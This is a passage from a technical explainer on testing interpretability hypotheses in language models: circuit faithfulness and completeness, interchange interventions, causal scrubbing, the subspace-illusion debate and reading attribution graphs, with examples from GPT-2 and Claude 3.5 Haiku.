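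It is best to set the cutoffs before running the test. A researcher could decide to reject the position hypothesis if altering the position causes less than half of the S-inhibition drop. Any sensible cutoff would lead to the same conclusion if the results were 88% and 8%, but with 55% and 40%, a researcher who chose the cutoff afterwards could reach almost any conclusion.

### Predictions about new prompts

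The patching tests used the same sentence templates as the search. A stronger test uses a kind of prompt that wasn't used to form the hypothesis. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it perform worse. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the usual kind of prompt, so both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" on 23% of the prompts, up from 0.7%.

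A rival explanation is that any extra sentence distracts the model. To test this, the researchers also tried prompts whose middle sentence mentioned John instead of Mary. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the length of the prompt wasn't the problem.

This result supports the general idea that GPT-2 relies on repetition, but it is weaker evidence about the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The hypothesis also predicted only the direction of the change. The model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time, and the circuit doesn't explain how it did so.

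### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To judge the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when the researcher ablates every head outside $C$. Faithfulness is how close the two come:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the IOI circuit this gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56 and gives the figure of 87% reported earlier.

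A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism when either of two routes is sufficient. Wang and colleagues show this with a 13-head version of their circuit that has no backup or negative name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, which was better than that of their full 26-head circuit. But ablating the three name movers hardly hurts the full model, because the backup heads compensate. The small circuit lacks those backups, so the same ablation leaves it with no heads to write the answer.

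Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to the same damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher also ablates the heads in $K$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and the gap stayed small. They then built up sets greedily, one head at a time, to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

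The IOI circuit therefore fails its hardest completeness test. The greedy search looks for the worst case, so a gap of 3.09 isn't typical, but completeness requires a small gap for every set of heads. The search mostly found sets that combined heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in the same search. The full circuit's additional heads make it respond more like the model to simple knockouts, but they don't help in the worst cases.

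Minimality checks that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Removing one backup head may have no effect while the others are still there, so the researcher may first ablate a set $K$ of other heads. For every head $v$, there should be some $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the normal logit difference. This is a lenient standard, because 1% is small and the researcher can choose a different $K$ for each head.

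Shi and colleagues later replaced judgements like "small" and "large" with statistical tests. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than the other on a random prompt. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. To test minimality, they add random paths to the circuit and check whether removing an original edge matters more than removing an added one.

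Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models passed all three tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three, and a circuit for induction in a small model failed only equivalence. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, reduced faithfulness only slightly. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result on minimality, because a head can be necessary even if many of its connections aren't.

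The IOI and greater-than circuits are still far from arbitrary, since they were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The damage from removing a circuit is alone a poor measure of the circuit's quality. When Shi and colleagues removed components by substituting activations from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. The effect disappeared when they substituted zeros.

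The tests in this group use only the list of heads or edges, so a circuit could pass all of them even if every head had the wrong label. Testing the labels requires a different kind of experiment.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a component holds the value of a particular variable. The researcher replaces the component's output with one that should represent a different value, and uses the hypothesis to predict the model's new answer.

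An example adapted from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) shows the steps. A model reads three numbers and answers whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D combines the results, while the third number and component C are irrelevant.

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
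2. Work out what value A should have on the source, and what the answer to the base would be with that value.
3. Run the model on the source and save A's output.
4. Run the model on the base with the saved output in place of A's own, and compare the answer with the prediction.

| Base | Source | A's value on the source | Predicted answer to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | True | Changes from false to true |
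| (1, 2, 7) | (2, 9, 4) | False | Stays false |
| (1, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | True | Stays true |

The source (2, 9, 4) is the most useful here. Its own answer is true, because 9 is above 3. If A carried the model's final answer, this swap would change the base's answer to true, but the hypothesis predicts no change.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. At 100%, the algorithm correctly describes how the model responds to every swap the researcher tried. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

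A model may also spread one variable over many neurons or several heads. In that case, the researcher can swap only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction whose swaps best produce the predicted answers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to look for a variable in the IOI task that records whether the repeated name comes first. Swapping this variable between two prompts with opposite name orders should make the model switch to the other name.

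At the last token, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave 70% accuracy. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, 8.6 and 8.10, together scored less than 20%. The results fit the earlier evidence that these heads work jointly, and suggest that other heads in the layer also carry part of the signal.

A low score may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place or for the wrong variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation, which arises because someone has to choose which hypotheses to test. A high score is also limited, because the swaps don't test the parts of the model that the hypothesis leaves out. For example, they might miss a component that also computes whether the first number is above 3 but matters only when A fails.

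### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing as a general way of scoring explanations. It simultaneously tests everything that shouldn't matter under a hypothesis. The researcher replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still do the task.

In the example with three numbers, one round could go as follows:

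1. Take the input (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is true.
2. For D, choose a random input that also gives D the value true, such as (8, 0, 4). A should now be true and B false.
3. For A, choose a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and compute A's output from that 4. Take the second and third numbers from an unrelated input.
4. For B, choose a random input whose second number is not above 3, and compute B's output from that number. Take the first and third numbers from an unrelated input.
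5. For C, use its output on any random input.
6. Let D combine these outputs, and compare the model's answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The activations now come from several different inputs, but the answer should still be true. The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss. The score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

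where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal model's loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check whether the counts match and the sequence starts with an opening bracket, while a third checks that no bracket closes too early. Adding a claim about where the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding one about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more ways to fail. A score therefore means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis was, since even the claim that the whole model computes the answer would score 100%.

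The method also helped improve an explanation. On text where induction often helps, the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model scored only 35%. In that account, the keys depend only on the previous token, and the queries and values depend only on the current one. Redwood Research then allowed the heads to match three consecutive tokens, added information from layer 0 about the current position, and treated three layer 0 heads separately. These changes raised the score to 86%. The standard account had left out much of what these heads do, though it wasn't exactly wrong.

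Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset. If every first number above 3 were even and every other first number odd, "above 3" and "even" would allow the same replacements. The method also needs other inputs with the right property, and there may be none if the hypothesis specifies exact names at exact positions.

A false hypothesis can also score too well. Suppose an explanation of the IOI task leaves out the negative name movers. Scrubbing then replaces their outputs with ones from unrelated prompts, so they no longer lower the logit of the correct name. This raises the score and can hide the drop caused by other missing components. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most.

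Researchers have no agreed passing score for an explanation. In comments on the post, one of the researchers described the results for the IOI circuit as mediocre. A few months after the work, a commenter wrote of being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a serious objection to swapping learned directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showing that a swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

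Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units. An input $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network returns $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third normally carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

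| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first unit to push the second unit to 2, a value it never takes in a normal run. The output is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network stores $x$ in this direction.

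Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the name-order variable in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
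|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part has no effect on later computation. In an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output, so DAS has many such directions available to it. The warning sign is that patching a single direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, while patching the whole layer doesn't shift the model's preference the expected way. In the residual stream, patching the direction and patching the whole activation give consistent results. A second residual-stream direction, derived from what shifts the name movers' attention, also reversed the model's preference on average.

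Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They think these are real facts about how networks represent information, and that it is unreasonable to require useful directions to avoid the disconnected part. They argue that even the third unit of the toy network would fail the test. That unit also has a disconnected part, and when they removed that part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Removing the disconnected part shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, the direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the misleading direction also passes, because what remains of it points the same way.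 The toy network explains the problem well, but we can't use it to show that this test detects the problem.

Wu and colleagues separately criticize the GPT-2 result. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that halving a tiny logit difference would score 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same function in these circuits, so one that moves the logits halfway is important even if it never changes the answer alone. The normal logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a reduction of nearly half isn't tiny.

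The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about what a successful swap shows. Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the whole component is a sensible precaution when explaining a normal run of the model. It isn't decisive, because two parts of a component could each carry the variable and cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible that it happens in one MLP layer after another.

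### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without misleading directions, more than one explanation may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the possible circuits. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

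One component can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one is true" if we count only 0 as false, and "both are true" if we count only 2 as true. Either could be a step towards XOR.

Interchange interventions didn't resolve the ambiguity. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different arrangements across it. In larger networks, with five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect arrangement of an algorithm, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers but still left more than one possible explanation.

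These networks are tiny and the tasks are artificial, so the counts may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

A stricter criterion, such as completeness, would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, because they leave out other routes to the same answer. But a completeness test doesn't check labels, so it wouldn't reduce the number of interpretations of a circuit that passed. Choosing the simplest circuit also still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several different ways.

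Researchers also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works well for that purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this practical view, but argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond.

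A researcher can extend the shuffled-network control to the labels by checking whether a network with random weights supports an equally convincing explanation. Randomizing only one block, or using a partly trained version of the model, gives a more specific comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of control a low bar, because competing explanations can also pass it. When a network has several routes to the same answer, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. If two algorithms both fit, this means finding a swap for which they predict different answers.

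## Reading an attribution graph

The explanations so far were about heads and MLP layers, and each covered a whole family of prompts. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and most of its components are features, which are usually easier to label than heads. But hundreds of features can matter for one word of output, so much of the manual work is deciding which to group together and which to leave out.

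### How the graph is made

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current method at Anthropic by extending an algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The features come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate MLP layers. It reads what an MLP layer reads and predicts what the layer will write, with only a small fraction of its features active at a time. In Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

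$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model using a transcoder with 10 million features matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

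The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, and hold the attention patterns and normalization scale at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

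The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The connection strength adds up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, so the heads don't appear as nodes.

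With attention and normalization fixed, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it adds 2. A "state" feature adds 0.6 and an error term subtracts 0.4, for a total of 2.2. If the threshold is 1, the "Texas" feature is active. Without "Dallas", the total would be 0.2 and the "Texas" feature would be inactive.

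Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first scale the edges into each node, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.3 from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

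By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The table shows how much the node threshold matters for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
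|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. If one analyst starts from 27 nodes and another from 236, they could easily give different accounts of the same answer.

The type of transcoder also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the output has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph's shorter paths make it easier to read, but it leaves out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce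 each other. If the original model contains that chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

Reading an attribution graph takes much longer than computing one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

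### Labelling each feature

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the completion.

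The analyst begins by reading passages that activate each feature. Features in early layers often respond to one word or a few related words. Features in late layers often promote particular words, so the analyst can label them by their output even when the passages have no clear pattern. Features in the middle layers are harder to label, so the analyst also looks at what each one connects to.

For the Dallas prompt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another also activates on questions about state capitals, and one more responds to words for "capital" in several languages. Other features promote the word "Austin", and the researchers labelled these "say Austin".

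The analyst has to decide how precise a label should be. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. One person might label it "Texas" and another "Texas government". Lindsey and colleagues consider the legal part irrelevant to this prompt, but it could matter in a question about Texas courts.

Labels can also be wrong even when they fit the passages. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had made many mistakes when they relied on passages alone. For example, they had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 17 + 28. Most subjects have no complete list of cases to check against, so similar mistakes would be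 much harder to catch.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers treated them as a single step, or supernode. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues combined the various "capital" features in the same way and made other supernodes for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

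Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they want to make, they group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar connections. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic clustering method to reduce the manual work.

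Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the feature for Texas law and government belongs in the "Texas" supernode or with "capital", since a state capital is a seat of government. Their choice would also change the connections between the supernodes, because each connection is a weighted average over the features in the receiving group. An analyst who put the feature in "Texas" would attribute its effect to the route from "Dallas", while one who put it with "capital" would attribute it to the route from "capital".

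Some features are hard to group because they respond to unrelated things. For a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". This is defensible because the feature was active on his name, but a reader who sees only the supernode's label wouldn't know that it includes a feature that responds more strongly to something else.

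How features are grouped can change the result of an experiment. In the acronym graph, the supernode "say _A" (say a word with A as its second letter) contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, but the effect was clear at five times that strength. An analyst who divides a large supernode into small ones might therefore conclude that none of them matters.

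The analyst also discards nodes that survived the pruning. Many features have an obvious role that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring". In an addition problem, for example, some features only register that the prompt is about numbers. The model needs them, but they don't explain how it picks the right number. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the answer their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out such features. The analyst therefore has no equivalent of the IOI circuit's 87% to show when too much has been discarded.

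A late feature in the Dallas graph is a harder case. It makes "Austin" less likely when "Austin" is the probable next word. An analyst could reasonably leave this feature out, since it doesn't help explain why the model chooses Austin. But explaining how confident the model is would require it, just as explaining the IOI task requires the negative name movers.

### Following the paths from Dallas to Austin

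After forming the supernodes, the analyst looks for the strongest paths between the prompt and the answer. In the Dallas graph, two of these paths meet at "say Austin". "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".

The graph also contains shortcuts. "Texas" and "say a capital" each promote the answer directly as well as through "say Austin", and some Dallas features connect directly to Austin features without going through Texas. An analyst who discards the direct connection from Dallas to Austin will describe two-step reasoning, while one who thinks it is the most important part will describe a memorised association. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does both, although they mostly analyse the two-step route.

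The proposed mechanism is that the model uses Dallas to identify Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to get Austin. Researchers can test this mechanism by changing the intermediate step.

### Suppressing and swapping features in the real model

The graph describes the corrected copy, so the experiments have to use the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. To suppress a supernode, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. They calculated how this would change the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, held those outputs at the new values, and let the later layers run.

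To replace Texas with another state, the researchers first made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In that graph, "California" features have the same role as the "Texas" features in the original. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones.

| Intervention | What the two-step mechanism predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
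| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" does not | As predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model no longer names a capital | As predicted |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" | As predicted |

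The first result also fits the rival explanation that the model memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing "Dallas" would break that link too, and "say a capital" could still lead the model to name some other capital. The swap is a better test because the direct link alone would not explain the answer "Sacramento". A test on a different model, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Zahedi and colleagues could usually redirect Gemma-3-4B-it's answer to questions of this kind by changing the state represented at the city's position.

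The swap doesn't show how much the direct link normally contributes, since a strong enough change to the state could override it. Researchers choose the strength by trial and error. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values, or inject them at well above their usual activation, to change an answer. They think their interventions capture only part of the real mechanism, so the extra strength has to make up for the rest. But a very strong injection could produce activations the model never normally has, a concern similar to the one Makelov and colleagues raise about learned directions. In the acronym experiments, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so the results look somewhat better than those of a typical intervention.

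Some of the agreement is also guaranteed. If the graph shows that feature A promotes feature B, suppressing A up to the layer where B reads its input will weaken B, because the researchers calculate both the connection and the effect from the same fixed weights. The more informative test is whether the change continues to a later feature C and to the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

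Such a prediction can be partly wrong. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one route that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The model does seem to use two separate routes, but the explanation of how it gets the last digit is incomplete.

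Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the corrected copy and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Claims about nearby features are therefore more trustworthy than claims about long chains.

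### Why a head attended where it did

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym graph, "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

For some prompts this omission makes the graph nearly useless. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" features earlier in the text promote the word "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Path patching between heads can show why a head attends to a particular token, and Wang and colleagues used it this way to study the name movers' queries.

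Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's attention score (before the softmax) divides into a term for each pair of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_i$ and $a_i$ are the features and their activations at the position that reads, and $g_j$ and $b_j$ are those at the position it reads from. The analyst sorts the terms by size and labels the feature pairs in the largest ones. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to show which heads need explaining.

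This second calculation is difficult with transcoders because information can pass between two features through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues instead learned features from the residual stream at every layer, so each connection crosses only one layer. However, the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the connections may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt.

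In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to remove the feature in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because the remaining heads would otherwise have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

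They also studied how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the later features received similar input from "banana", but different heads carried it. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. In the yellow prompt, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model would recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. An ordinary attribution graph couldn't have shown which heads carried the input, because it combines the contributions of all the heads.

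The pairs of features explain a score at one position, but how much a head attends to that position also depends on the scores at other positions. An analyst may also need to know why those other scores were low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important negative terms. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still describe a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they propose another way to divide a head's queries and keys into interpretable parts.

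### Error nodes and inactive features

An error node contains whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. It affects later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretable content, so an analyst tracing a path backward has to stop there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the analyst can't trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this.

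Error nodes also limited Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that certain heads attend to the right option because "correct answer" features are active there. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid what other positions contributed.

The graph also leaves out features whose inactivity affected the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. If the model wrongly attempts an answer, the cause may be that something suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a graph of active features won't contain them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, and one with an unfamiliar name,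 such as the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair.

Once analysts suspect a particular inactive feature, they can add it to the graph, because the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, which exists even when the feature is inactive. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating models, calculates its graphs from this value for the same reason. But a transcoder can have tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, so analysts still need a reason to suspect a particular one.

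### Other prompts and other models

An attribution graph shows how the model computed one answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a program's execution trace. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Combining graphs from several prompts is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode would have different members on different prompts, and the analyst would have to decide each time whether it represents the same step. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) provides software for comparing and combining graphs in Gemma-2-2B.

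Ameisen and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by studying the parts of the connections that are the same for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections had no effect in practice because they linked features that were never active together. When the researchers kept only the features that respond to addition problems, most of the remaining connections made sense.

Several groups have since repeated the work on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B also completes a version of the Dallas prompt through "Texas" features, with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. In Llama-3.2-1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends, and changing them altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". When the group wrote, nobody had reproduced Kamath and colleagues' attention method on an open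 model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the original method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. Human experts still derived the final circuit from each graph.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2. Its graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" differed from Hanna and colleagues' circuit of heads and MLP layers. Some features were active only for start years close to 11, where they promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the start year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd start years, which doesn't help with the task.

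GPT-2 might do the task with these narrow rules, or the rules might be an artifact of the transcoder. The transcoder is trained to keep few features active at a time, which can split one general computation into many special cases. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup tables. The Goodfire researchers suggest that comparing graphs for many start years could give a more general account of the circuit.

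## Writing the result as an algorithm

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as a short procedure: find the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. This is easy to remember, but readers can't use it to calculate how strongly GPT-2 will prefer the other name. Other analyses produce a program, an equation or a list of rules of thumb, and each form lets readers check different predictions.

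### One model in several forms

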